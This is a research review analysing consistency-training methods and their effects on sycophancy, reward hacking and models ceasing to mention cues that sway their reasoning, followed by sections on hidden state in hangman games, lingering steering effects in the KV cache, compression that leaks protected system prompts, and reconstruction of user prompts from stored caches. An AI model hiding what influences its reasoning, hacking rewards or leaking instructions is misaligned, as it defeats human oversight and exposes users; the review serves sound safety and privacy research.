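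Damage to the models could by itself produce much of the pattern in the table. A model that can't write a sensible answer will rarely manage to hack a reward. The test for emergent misalignment leaves out incoherent responses. In the sycophancy test, a judge model must label each reply as either "agreed" or "corrected", so a muddled reply that corrects nothing could count as agreement. The extent of the damage is unclear because the paper's tables conflict. The label-generating runs average 52% on MMLU in one table, but about 33% when the scores are broken down by model.

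### Why the sycophancy result differs from earlier ones

In the original experiments, ACT made five ordinary models less sycophantic and changed their MMLU accuracy by only a few points. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the models' starting point. Ordinary models usually answer a clean prompt well, so consistency training reinforces good behaviour. Africa and Mani's own models were already sycophantic, and they say these models' answers to clean prompts often had the same fault.

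This explanation doesn't fit the paper's example of a clean prompt, which asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. The wrapped version states that the user thinks the answer is 14 and asks whether this is right. The clean prompt contains no opinion for the model to agree with. The model might still open every reply with a confirmation, because it saw little else in training. The faulty models' accuracy on plain questions would help to settle this. The evaluation measured this accuracy, but the paper doesn't give the results.

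The explanation is also harder to apply to ACT, which uses no answers. The activations on the clean prompt would already have to carry a tendency to agree, which is possible because the activations at the end of a prompt determine how the reply begins. But if the tendency were equally strong on both prompts, matching their activations would leave sycophancy roughly unchanged. For ACT to raise the rate by 18.8 points in this way, the model would have to be more inclined to agree when the user had given no answer than when they had. A faulty starting model can therefore explain why ACT didn't reduce sycophancy, but probably not why sycophancy increased.

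The two versions of ACT also seem to differ in where their targets come from. Irpan and Turner used fixed targets from the initial model. Africa and Mani write in their appendix that they ran the clean prompt again at every training step with the model in evaluation mode, and they mention no frozen copy. Evaluation mode turns off the dropout used in training but doesn't restore the original weights, so their targets probably came from the model as it stood at each step.

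A moving target can drift a long way. Suppose that one number in the activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the wrapped prompt, and that every change to the weights that lowers the wrapped value by 1 also lowers the clean value by 0.8. With a frozen target, training stops when the wrapped value reaches 2. With a moving target, each change closes the gap by only 0.2, so the two values meet at −10, far from the original clean value of 2. This drift could explain some of the lost accuracy.

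The choice of token positions may have made things worse. In the sycophancy example, the clean prompt ends with "56 and 21" and the wrapped one with "Is this right?", so the only ending they could share is the chat format. According to the appendix, the method aligns the two prompts on their "overlapping suffix". If this means their last positions, even where the words differ, training would have pushed the activations for some words towards those for unrelated words. Training on all positions had already failed in the original experiments.

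Even a frozen target would come from the faulty model in this experiment. That needn't be a problem if the fault depends on the cue. For emergent misalignment, every fine-tuning example included a line about being willing to take significant risks, and the clean prompts leave this line out. The model may well give better advice without it, and if so, the clean prompts are good targets.

Something similar may explain Gautam and Shah's results in *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*. Inoculation prompting means fine-tuning a model on examples of bad behaviour with a prompt that asks for that behaviour, so that the model is less likely to show it without the prompt. The model can still show it under certain prompts. When given a "malicious evil" prompt, models that had been through inoculation and consistency training were misaligned about 11–17% of the time, compared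 with an average of 60.1% for the original models.

A fair test of whether ACT entrenches sycophancy would first measure how the faulty model answers the clean prompts. It would then apply ACT with a frozen reference and matching tokens, and check that general accuracy doesn't drop. So far, the 18.8-point rise is a reason for caution about only one implementation.

### Are stable faults strengthened and brittle ones suppressed?

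Africa and Mani propose as a general rule that consistency training strengthens a fault that stays the same when the prompt or the sampling changes, and weakens one that doesn't. This makes sense for methods that reward agreement, because they reinforce the most common answer. If a model flatters the user in nine out of ten versions of an answer, training reinforces the flattery, but if it cheats in only three out of ten, training reinforces the honest answer.

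The evidence is a comparison of the training answers that an 8B and a 70B model with the same fault produced for the same prompts. The difference between the two models, measured by KL divergence, was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, whereas the hacks varied a lot. But the rule is about whether one model's fault survives a change in its own prompt or sampling, and comparing two models doesn't measure that.

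The other two faults don't clearly support the rule. The paper defines emergent misalignment as coherent misbehaviour but counts it among the brittle faults in its conclusion. Spurious correlations showed no systematic change. The effect on reward hacking also reversed in the 70B models, where the label-generating methods increased it in all ten runs, by an average of 23.0 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently, which would make the fault stable. That may be true, but it is an explanation after the fact, and the ten runs started from only two faulty models. The rule would be more convincing if someone first measured how stable a fault is and then predicted how consistency training would affect it.

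### Selection is probably not the main cause

For methods that choose among several answers, Africa and Mani prove a more exact condition. Let S be the score that the method uses to choose, and let

η(s) = the probability that an answer shows the fault, given that its score is s

If η never decreases as the score rises, choosing the best-scoring of k answers makes the fault at least as likely as in a single answer, and the probability never falls as k increases. If η never increases, the opposite holds. The proof rests on the fact that the best of k independent scores tends to be higher than a single score:

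P(best score ≤ t) = P(one score ≤ t)ᵏ

Suppose half of all answers score high and half score low, and the fault appears in 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones. A single answer then shows the fault 50% of the time. If the highest-scoring of three answers is chosen, it scores low only when all three do, which has a 1/8 chance. The chosen answer therefore shows the fault in 7/8 × 60% + 1/8 × 40% = 57.5% of cases. If the fault is equally common at both scores, selection doesn't change how often it appears.

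In most of the measured curves, the rate of the fault varied by less than 10 points from the lowest-scoring tenth of answers to the highest. In a typical case, the rate of reward hacking in the 70B instruction-tuned model stayed between 47% and 56%. Even a 20-point gap changed the rate by only 7.5 points in the example above, so selection can't explain changes of 20 points or more. The proposition also covers only the answers that go into training, not what the model learns from them.

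Africa and Mani then varied k from 1 to 16 for reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B. With k = 1 there is nothing to choose from, yet hacking still fell by 22.0% with Self-Rewarding, 17.1% with Self-Confidence and 14.6% with Diverse-Decoding. Each was the method's best result or close to it. The starting rate was 22.78%, or 41 out of 180 responses, and nearly all the changes are multiples of 1/41, so they look like relative changes. The largest would then be 9 fewer hacks. If the responses are independent, two sets of 180 would typically differ by about 8 hacks by chance, so this test can't show which k is best.

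A better control is greedy self-training. The faulty model answers each prompt by choosing the most probable token at each step, then trains on those answers with no scoring or filtering. The table compares the average changes, in points.

| Fault | Greedy self-training | Range across the five label-generating methods |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −7.1 | −27.7 to −1.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −0.8 | −5.3 to +0.2 |
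| Spurious correlation | +1.2 | −3.9 to +2.5 |
| Sycophancy | −0.7 | −1.7 to +7.8 |

Three of the five methods reduced reward hacking less than self-training did, so much of the benefit seems to come from training on the model's own answers to new prompts. Diverse-Decoding, which reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points, clearly had some further benefit.

Self-training didn't increase sycophancy on average, and Africa and Mani infer that the other methods' scoring and selection steps cause the increase. The evidence for this is weak. The largest increases came from Self-Refinement (+7.8) and Self-Rewarding (+6.0), and neither involves selecting among candidate answers as the paper describes them. Only Multi-View Consistency was significantly worse than self-training (p = 0.042), and that p-value isn't corrected for testing several methods. The researchers also point out that most of the methods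 sample answers at random, while self-training doesn't.

This whole part of the argument, including the proposition and the control, concerns the label-generating methods. ACT doesn't produce or select answers, so the flat curves and the self-training result can't explain its effect on sycophancy. The results for 70B models can't explain it either, because the ACT and BCT runs used only the smaller models.

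### Instruction-tuned models

The danger may be limited to certain models. With the label-generating methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani conclude that training on human feedback protects a model from this effect. They didn't make the same comparison for ACT.

Human feedback may not be the reason, though. The base Llama model accounts for about a fifth of the sycophancy runs on smaller models, so its rise of 19.8 points contributes about 4 points to the overall average increase of 4.2. The three models other than the two Llama versions must have risen by less than half a point on average, and two of them, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, also appear to be base models. Something particular to base Llama would explain the results at least as well as the lack of human feedback.

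Consistency training can also affect behaviour that nobody was trying to change. On StrongREJECT, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. A lower score is safer. (One passage in the appendix has the scale the wrong way round and describes the same rise as an improvement in safety.)

The paper's title in the conference listing, *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*, is milder and describes the results better. The results are fairly good evidence that these methods can increase or reduce a model's faults, but much weaker evidence that they entrench stable faults.

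### Influenced by a cue but silent about it

A model may also keep a fault but stop showing signs of it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this to check what influenced the answer. For example, a model might write "the user seems to favour B" and then pick B. BCT could remove that sign, because its training answers come from clean prompts and so never mention the cue.

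Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained with one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong option, and tested on six:

- the argument used in training;
- a suggested answer;
- a distracting fact;
- worked examples with wrong answers;
- worked examples with a misleading pattern of squares;
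- a "post hoc" cue, the only one that involves several turns of conversation.

The training questions came from two sets of logic and common-sense problems. The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions.

The team used two main measures. The switch rate is the share of questions on which the model chooses the suggested option with the cue but not without it. The mention rate, computed only for questions on which the model switched, is the share of responses that contain text that would make no sense without the cue. A fall in the mention rate is a bad sign because it suggests that the model is still following the cue but its responses no longer mention it.

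BCT substantially reduced the mention rate in both models, both for the cue used in training and on average for the other five. The team call this obfuscation. As a control, they also trained models on pairs of identical clean prompts to test whether fine-tuning in general caused the drop, and concluded that the consistency training itself did.

The measure has a weakness because the set of switched questions changes with training. Suppose a model switches on 100 questions before training and mentions the cue on 60 of them. If training corrects 50 of those 60, the model still switches on 50 questions and mentions the cue on 10. The mention rate has fallen from 60% to 20%, although the model has not stopped mentioning the cue on any question where it still switches. Some switches also happen by chance. On questions too hard for it, a model that ignored the cue and guessed evenly among five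 options would still switch 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the time, and it would have no reason to mention the cue. As training removes the cue's real influence, chance switches make up a larger share of the remaining switches.

### Matching rates instead of responses

The team's alternative, Rate Matching Consistency Training, provides a useful comparison. It rewards the model for choosing the suggested option equally often with and without the cue, and leaves the rest of the response free. For each question, the model writes 128 responses to the clean prompt and 128 to the wrapped one. Let p be the share of wrapped responses that choose the suggested option and p_ref the share of clean ones. A wrapped response then gets the reward

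r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

where T is 1 if that response chooses the suggested option and 0 if it doesn't. For example, if p is 0.40 and p_ref is 0.05, a response that follows the cue gets −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets +0.35 × 0.40 = +0.14. Reinforcement learning then makes the second kind more common. Once the two rates are equal, the reward is 0 for every response. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

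| Result | BCT | Rate matching |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate, trained cue | Fell in both models | Fell in both, but by less |
| Average switch rate, other five cues, Llama | Fell | Fell by about as much |
| Average switch rate, other five cues, GPT-OSS | No significant change | Fell |
| Mention rate, trained cue | Fell substantially in both | Fell in GPT-OSS, no significant fall in Llama |
| Average mention rate, other five cues | Fell substantially in both | Rose in GPT-OSS, no significant fall in Llama |

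BCT failed to reduce the average switch rate for new cues in GPT-OSS mainly because it made the model more susceptible to the post hoc cue.

The Llama results on new cues are the best evidence of obfuscation. Both methods reduced switching by about the same amount, but only BCT significantly lowered the mention rate. If the rate fell only because training corrected some questions and left chance switches behind, it should have fallen about equally with both methods. The two methods may have corrected different questions, but the simplest explanation is that training on whole responses teaches the model not to mention the cue.

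Rate matching does not guarantee openness, since the mention rate for the trained cue still fell in GPT-OSS. Imran and colleagues explain that if responses that mention the cue also tend to follow it, a penalty for following the cue will also discourage mentioning it. They also cite earlier research in which training on outcomes alone changed how models reasoned.

The method also doesn't ensure that the answers are the same. The reward depends only on whether the model picked the suggested option, so the right answer and a wrong answer that wasn't suggested earn the same reward. The target is still the model's own behaviour, so if the model chooses the suggested option 40% of the time on both prompts, the reward is 0 and the fault stays. The method can use several reference prompts and take the lowest rate among them as the target, which would help if at least one of them brings out good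 behaviour.

Rate matching needs fewer questions than BCT but more computation. In the team's tuning experiments, BCT took at least 2,000 examples to reduce switching significantly, while rate matching did so with 64 questions. With two prompts per question and 128 responses per prompt, those 64 questions require 16,384 responses. BCT used a quarter as many examples in total, 2,048 with cues and 2,048 ordinary instructions.

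### Would ACT also hide a cue?

Imran and colleagues argue that ACT also discourages a model from mentioning the cue, because it pushes the activations towards those produced by a prompt without the cue. This is an inference, since their experiments tested only BCT. Irpan, Turner and colleagues found that the two methods change a model in different ways, so a side effect of one may not apply to the other.

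ACT puts less direct pressure on what the model writes. Its loss covers only the prompt, so it never penalises a sentence about the cue, and response tokens can still attend to the cue after training. But the activations at the end of the prompt may already contain a rough plan for the response. If so, matching them to the clean prompt's activations would favour a response that doesn't mention the cue. Taking the same two measures on the same two models before and after ACT would show which effect is stronger.

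## Keeping internal state between turns, and what stored activations expose

The methods covered so far change what a model computes from its input text. Some kinds of consistency depend on information that isn't in that text. The host of a hangman game, for example, must think of a word, keep it hidden from the player, and answer every guess in line with it. A chat model that hosts the game often has no fixed word, and keeping its activations between turns helps only in special cases.

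### Hangman and the impossibility theorem

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, use the game to define a class of tasks. The assistant privately chooses a secret s at the start. From then on, a fixed rule R gives the correct reply to each new message x, based on the secret and the conversation so far, H. In hangman, the rule lists the positions of the guessed letter. They ask for two properties:

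- **Hidden-state consistency:** every reply equals R(s, H, x) for one fixed secret s.
- **Public underdetermination:** until the guesses settle the game, at least two words still fit the visible conversation.

They prove that no system can guarantee both if its replies depend only on the visible conversation. Two candidate words are enough to show this. Suppose the board shows six blanks, the secret is either GALAXY or JUNGLE, and the user guesses A. The correct reply for GALAXY puts an A in the second and fourth positions, and the correct reply for JUNGLE is that there is no A. The visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the model gives the GALAXY reply with the same probability q in both. Consistency requires q = 1 if the word is GALAXY and q = 0 if it is JUNGLE, and no single q can be both. Choosing at random doesn't help, because with q = 0.5 the model is wrong half the time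 whichever word is the secret.

The two words come from one of three games the team played in November 2025, one each with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In the first turn, Gemini's reasoning summary gave GALAXY as the secret word. Chat services usually discard the reasoning after each reply, and in the next turn the summary gave JUNGLE. Gemini then told the player that the word had no A.

The theorem is slightly too strong as worded, because its proof requires the secret word to vary. A model that plays PLANET in every game can answer every guess correctly from the visible conversation alone, while several words remain possible to the player. It therefore meets both definitions without memory. But such a model can't stay consistent with a secret word that could have been different in that game.

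### Giving the model private notes

To test whether the model had a fixed secret word, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word, testing five candidates that fitted the board, including the revealed word. A game counted as consistent if the model said yes to the revealed word, said no to the other four, and hadn't given the word away earlier.

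They ran the same test on a medical exercise, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden condition and a student asks about symptoms. Each combination of model, method and task had 50 games at a temperature of 0.3. These are the main methods:

- **No memory:** the model sees only the visible conversation.
- **Retrieval:** one of four existing memory systems stores facts from the conversation and looks them up later.
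- **All reasoning kept:** the model sees its private reasoning from every earlier turn.
- **Optional notes:** the model has a private text file and decides when to rewrite it.
- **Automatic notes:** a separate step rewrites the file after every reply, using the model's private reasoning.

The table gives the percentage of consistent games. For retrieval, it shows the best of the four systems.

| Task and model | No memory | Retrieval | All reasoning kept | Optional notes | Automatic notes |
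|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS-20B | 2 | 6 | 94 | 50 | 76 |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS-120B | 12 | 14 | 82 | 72 | 98 |
| Hangman, Qwen3-32B | 4 | 6 | 94 | 12 | 92 |
| Hangman, Qwen3-235B | 12 | 8 | 98 | 78 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS-20B | 2 | 4 | 66 | 46 | 70 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS-120B | 26 | 50 | 54 | 50 | 96 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3-32B | 12 | 20 | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3-235B | 14 | 28 | 82 | 26 | 56 |

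A model that ignored the game and said yes to each candidate one time in five would pass in 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 8% of games. Models without private memory score about that low in hangman. Retrieval doesn't help because retrieval systems store what the user and the assistant said, and neither said the secret word.

Retrieval with GPT-OSS-120B scored 50% on the diagnosis task, which doesn't fit the claim that such systems do no better than a model without memory. The loophole in the theorem may partly explain this. A model that picks the same disease every time can be consistent without memory, and GPT-OSS-120B strongly favoured sarcoidosis when asked to reveal the condition. The team didn't check how much of the score came from repeated choices.

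Automatic notes beat the full reasoning in five of the eight rows, although the team had intended the full reasoning as an upper limit. A note that plainly states the secret may be easier for a model to use than pages of old reasoning. It is also shorter, typically under 100 tokens, or about a tenth of the length. However, notes can't prevent a model from revealing the secret, which was a common failure for Qwen3-32B on the diagnosis task.

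The number of turns before the test made little difference. Playing hangman, GPT-OSS-120B scored 96–98% with automatic notes and 8–18% with no memory, whether it was tested after two, four, six or eight turns. But all the successful methods here store text and put it back in the prompt rather than keeping activations.

### A choice that the model never made

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, examined what a model holds internally after being told to choose in secret. The test gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The test script wrote the "DONE" in place of the models. When later asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten.

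Every run had the same text up to that question and therefore the same activations, so they could not hold a different choice in each run. The model might still have favoured one option every time, as with PLANET, but then its answers would have clustered on that option.

In another version, the system prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, and the models gave that option about 99.9% of the answer probability. When Shkolnikov asked for the value listed under the option instead of the option number, both models got it right in all 160 cases. In a third version, Shkolnikov put the model's own randomly sampled answer into the conversation as its choice, and the model's later preference matched that answer about 99% of the time.

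In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Yifan Luo and colleagues (2026) asked models about a secret at different points in a guessing game and interpreted the changing answers as a drifting belief. However, Shkolnikov found similar drift when no secret had been chosen, and almost none when the prompt contained one. So a model that names 3 early in the game and 7 later may never have held a belief about the secret.

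The test used scripted replies, so the models could not reason before "DONE". If a model picked an option in its private reasoning, that choice would exist for as long as the reasoning stayed available. This matches the hangman results, where keeping the reasoning worked.

### Why keeping the cache doesn't create a secret

A system can keep the KV cache from one turn to the next, but an ordinary cache is determined by the tokens, so two games with the same text have the same cache. The cache in Shkolnikov's first version therefore contained no more information about a private choice than the text did.

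Systems that serve language models rely on the tokens determining everything in an ordinary cache. When memory runs short, they delete the cache of an idle conversation and recompute it from the text when the user returns, as *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) describes. If the cache held anything else, deleting and recomputing it would change the model's answers.

A private choice can enter the cache in two ways. The model can write the word in hidden tokens, such as private reasoning. If the system keeps the cache entries for that reasoning, later turns can attend to them, which amounts to keeping all the reasoning. Alternatively, an intervention can change activations directly, for instance by copying them from a run whose prompt contained the word.

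Hidden tokens may also leave traces after the system removes them. Suppose a model reasons about GALAXY and then prints six blanks. It computes the cache entries for the blanks while attending to the reasoning, so those entries may still contain information about the word if the system later deletes only the entries for the reasoning. This is plausible because Christensen and colleagues found that cached activations for an instruction could carry a whole program that the instruction didn't mention. But the trace would vanish whenever the server deleted the cache and recomputed it from the visible text, so the model's word would depend on how busy the server was. This follows from how transformers work, but none of the studies discussed here tested it.

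### When an intervention stops but its effects stay

The same reasoning applies to steering and capping. Suppose a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream after layer 15 only while the model reads one message. The layers above 15 compute that message's keys and values from the altered activations, and these stay in the cache. Tokens in the next turn attend to them, even though the researcher adds nothing at those tokens' positions.

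A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. If steering has shifted the value vector at position i by Δvᵢ, and a new token gives that position a share aᵢ of its attention, then the new token receives an extra

Σ aᵢ Δvᵢ

from that attention head. For example, if every steered position has the same shift Δ and together they get 40% of the attention, the new token receives 0.4Δ. The formula leaves out the altered keys, which also change the attention shares.

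There is some evidence that editing the cache can influence later text. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes the cached keys and values at one token position, once, after the model has read the prompt. Every later token can attend to the changed entries, so the edit guides the response without further intervention. That edit is deliberate, though, whereas the question here is what ordinary steering unintentionally leaves in the cache.

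Another experiment suggests that the leftover effect could be weak. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a test that added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all fourteen cases, the steering effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, at about layers 22–24 in a Qwen model and 18–25 in a Llama model. So the model didn't quickly turn the vector into something that could last without it. But the test tracked the effect across layers, not across turns.

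The text that a steered model writes also stays in the conversation, and it can influence later answers even with a fresh cache. An experiment would separate the effect of the text from that of the cached activations by steering one reply, turning steering off, and then continuing the conversation twice, once with the old cache and once with a cache recomputed from the text. Any systematic difference would come from the altered activations. This difference would matter most for a correction that turns on only when needed, because a mistaken correction could keep affecting replies after it had stopped, and the effect of a useful one could disappear when the server cleared its cache.

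### Instructions lost from a compressed cache

Keeping the full cache for a long conversation can take up tens of gigabytes of scarce accelerator memory, according to *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cloud services run these models. Many systems therefore compress the cache by permanently dropping entries. A typical method, described in *KV-Rescue* (2026), scores each entry, for example by the total attention it has received, and keeps the B entries with the highest scores. Later tokens can't use a dropped entry unless the system recomputes or retrieves it.

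In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) measured which instructions compression loses. They tested five methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using 541 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing in a given language. They compressed only the instructions and always took the most probable next token. The compression ratio r is the share of entries dropped.

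Some kinds of instruction failed at much lower compression ratios (r) than others. In prompts with several instructions, for example, the models almost always wrote in the required language at low compression, but this ability declined quickly as r increased. Prompts with several instructions also began to fail at lower ratios than prompts with one. An instruction's difficulty therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the team suggests that the methods may also drop more of some instructions than of others.

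They examined this with system prompts in two parts. A "defence" told the model not to reveal its instructions, and a "directive" gave it a task. One test checked whether the model still carried out the directive. The other asked it to reveal its instructions and measured how much of the directive appeared in the reply, using ROUGE-L recall. (This is the share of the original words that reappear in the same order, so 7 words out of 10 gives 0.7.)

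When the defence came first, the model followed the directive well under most compression methods, even at very high ratios, but it soon began to leak the directive as compression increased. Measuring only how well it followed the directive would therefore have made compression look nearly harmless. At the highest ratios, leakage fell again because the model had lost the text it was supposed to protect, so a low leakage score can mean either that the defence works or that there is nothing left to leak.

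The share of entries kept from each part explains much of this. Here is an invented example with 100 entries, half of which the method has to drop:

| | Entries | Kept by a biased method | Kept in equal proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 20 | 2 (10%) | 10 (50%) |
| Directive | 80 | 48 (60%) | 40 (50%) |

Both methods save the same amount of memory, but the biased one has removed almost all of the defence. StreamingLLM, one of the two most biased methods in the study, keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, so an instruction near the start loses most of its entries. The models followed the directive much less well when Chen and colleagues put it first. Compression therefore adds a new source of inconsistency, because the order of two instructions should rarely affect whether a model obeys them.

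K-Norm dropped nearly equal shares of both parts, yet it still leaked and lost accuracy, probably because it dropped the wrong entries within each part. The researchers propose protecting words that a person has marked as important and balancing the dropped entries across instructions. They report that both changes reduce leakage with little loss in following the directive. Both require someone to mark words or divide the prompt into instructions beforehand, which is easier for a fixed system prompt than for a long conversation.

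*Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026) instead puts a statistical limit on how often compression makes a response worse than the full cache would. Because the limit covers requests overall, nearly all the failures could still involve one rarely tested instruction, such as a defence, unless the tests include it.

### Recovering a user's text from stored activations

Stored activations can expose the text they were computed from. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, tried to reconstruct prompts from cached keys and values, using 1,000 samples of real conversations and seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They assume that an attacker has a copy of the cache and the weights of the model or a related one. A cloud provider might have both, but an ordinary chatbot user wouldn't.

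The table shows the best ROUGE-L score they achieved from a single layer's cache, where 1 means they recovered the whole text.

| Weights available | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model (five models) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| The base version of a fine-tuned model | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| A different model (Llama 1 for Llama 2) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

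To someone with the right weights, a cache exposes about as much as the plain text. Fine-tuning gives some protection, mostly in the middle layer, though Luo and colleagues call reconstruction "highly effective" here too. Their best scores also depend on statistics about how the particular model behaves; without them, scores for the five models ranged from 0.36 to 0.84.

The paper focuses on keys and values, but it also cites earlier research that reconstructed text from hidden states. This matters for patching and ACT, which both record activations from prompts. If the prompts come from real users, it is safest to assume that the recorded activations are as sensitive as the conversations themselves.

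The same team proposes a protection called KV-Cloak, which scrambles the stored vectors with secret matrices and undoes the scrambling when the model needs them. They compared its cost with standard AES encryption and with adding random noise:

| Protection | Extra time per GB of cache | MMLU accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 66.8% |
| KV-Cloak | 15.4 ms | 66.8% |
| AES encryption | 3,020.9 ms | Not reported |
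| Random noise | 4.9 ms | 28.3% |

Computing a gigabyte of cache takes 3,438.5 ms, so KV-Cloak adds 0.45% and AES adds 88%. Noise is the worst choice because it lowered accuracy to near the 25% expected from guessing, and the researchers could still recover nearly all the text on the smallest model. With KV-Cloak, no reconstruction scored above 0.07 on the three models in the main comparison of protections.

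AES is probably slower in this table than it needs to be, so KV-Cloak's speed advantage may be smaller than it appears. The test ran unoptimised AES code one step at a time, whereas processors with built-in AES instructions can encrypt a gigabyte in well under a second. KV-Cloak's security is also less certain, because the evidence for it comes from its designers' own attacks and analysis, while AES has had decades of public testing. KV-Cloak also relies on secure hardware to protect its secret matrices.

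### Caches shared between users

Some leaks don't require access to the cache. Many services reuse one user's cache for another user when both prompts begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt. The reused entries are identical to those the model would have recomputed, so sharing doesn't change the answers. But it makes the response faster, and the speed can reveal that somebody else has sent the same text.

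*CachePrune* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a practical danger and cites three earlier demonstrations. Luo and colleagues think it is infeasible on current systems, because those systems match text in blocks of 16 tokens and an outsider would have to guess a whole block. Their calculation assumes that every sequence of tokens is equally likely. Real prompts are far more predictable, especially when they follow a template, so the risk is probably higher than the calculation implies.

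Turning off sharing between users removes the leak but can make responses much slower to start. For a 10,000-token prompt on Mistral 7B, the wait for the first token grew by up to 14 times. CachePrune instead shares everything except tokens that a detector marks as sensitive, such as names and account numbers. The user's own text made up 8.8% of the prompts the team analysed, and the detector marked 2.3% of that text, or about 0.2% of the whole. With CachePrune, the first token arrived up to 4.5 times sooner than without sharing.

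Someone could still guess the missing details from the shared text around them. In the team's test, the best available method recovered 2.2% of the sensitive details exactly and the meaning of 6.4%. These figures depend on what the detector counts as sensitive. A user may want to keep a question about a symptom private even if it contains no name or number, and any detail the detector misses goes into the shared cache.

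CachePrune also reuses cached entries for passages that appear after different earlier text. The model computed those entries while attending to the first user's whole prompt, including any private details before the passage, and cached entries can carry content from earlier text, as they did in Christensen and colleagues' experiments. To limit this, CachePrune reuses only passages whose tokens attend mainly to one another. The measured recovery rates cover only what someone could infer from the shared words. They don't measure whether a reused passage can carry private details into a stranger's answer, which is a separate question from whether the passage's processing speed reveals them.
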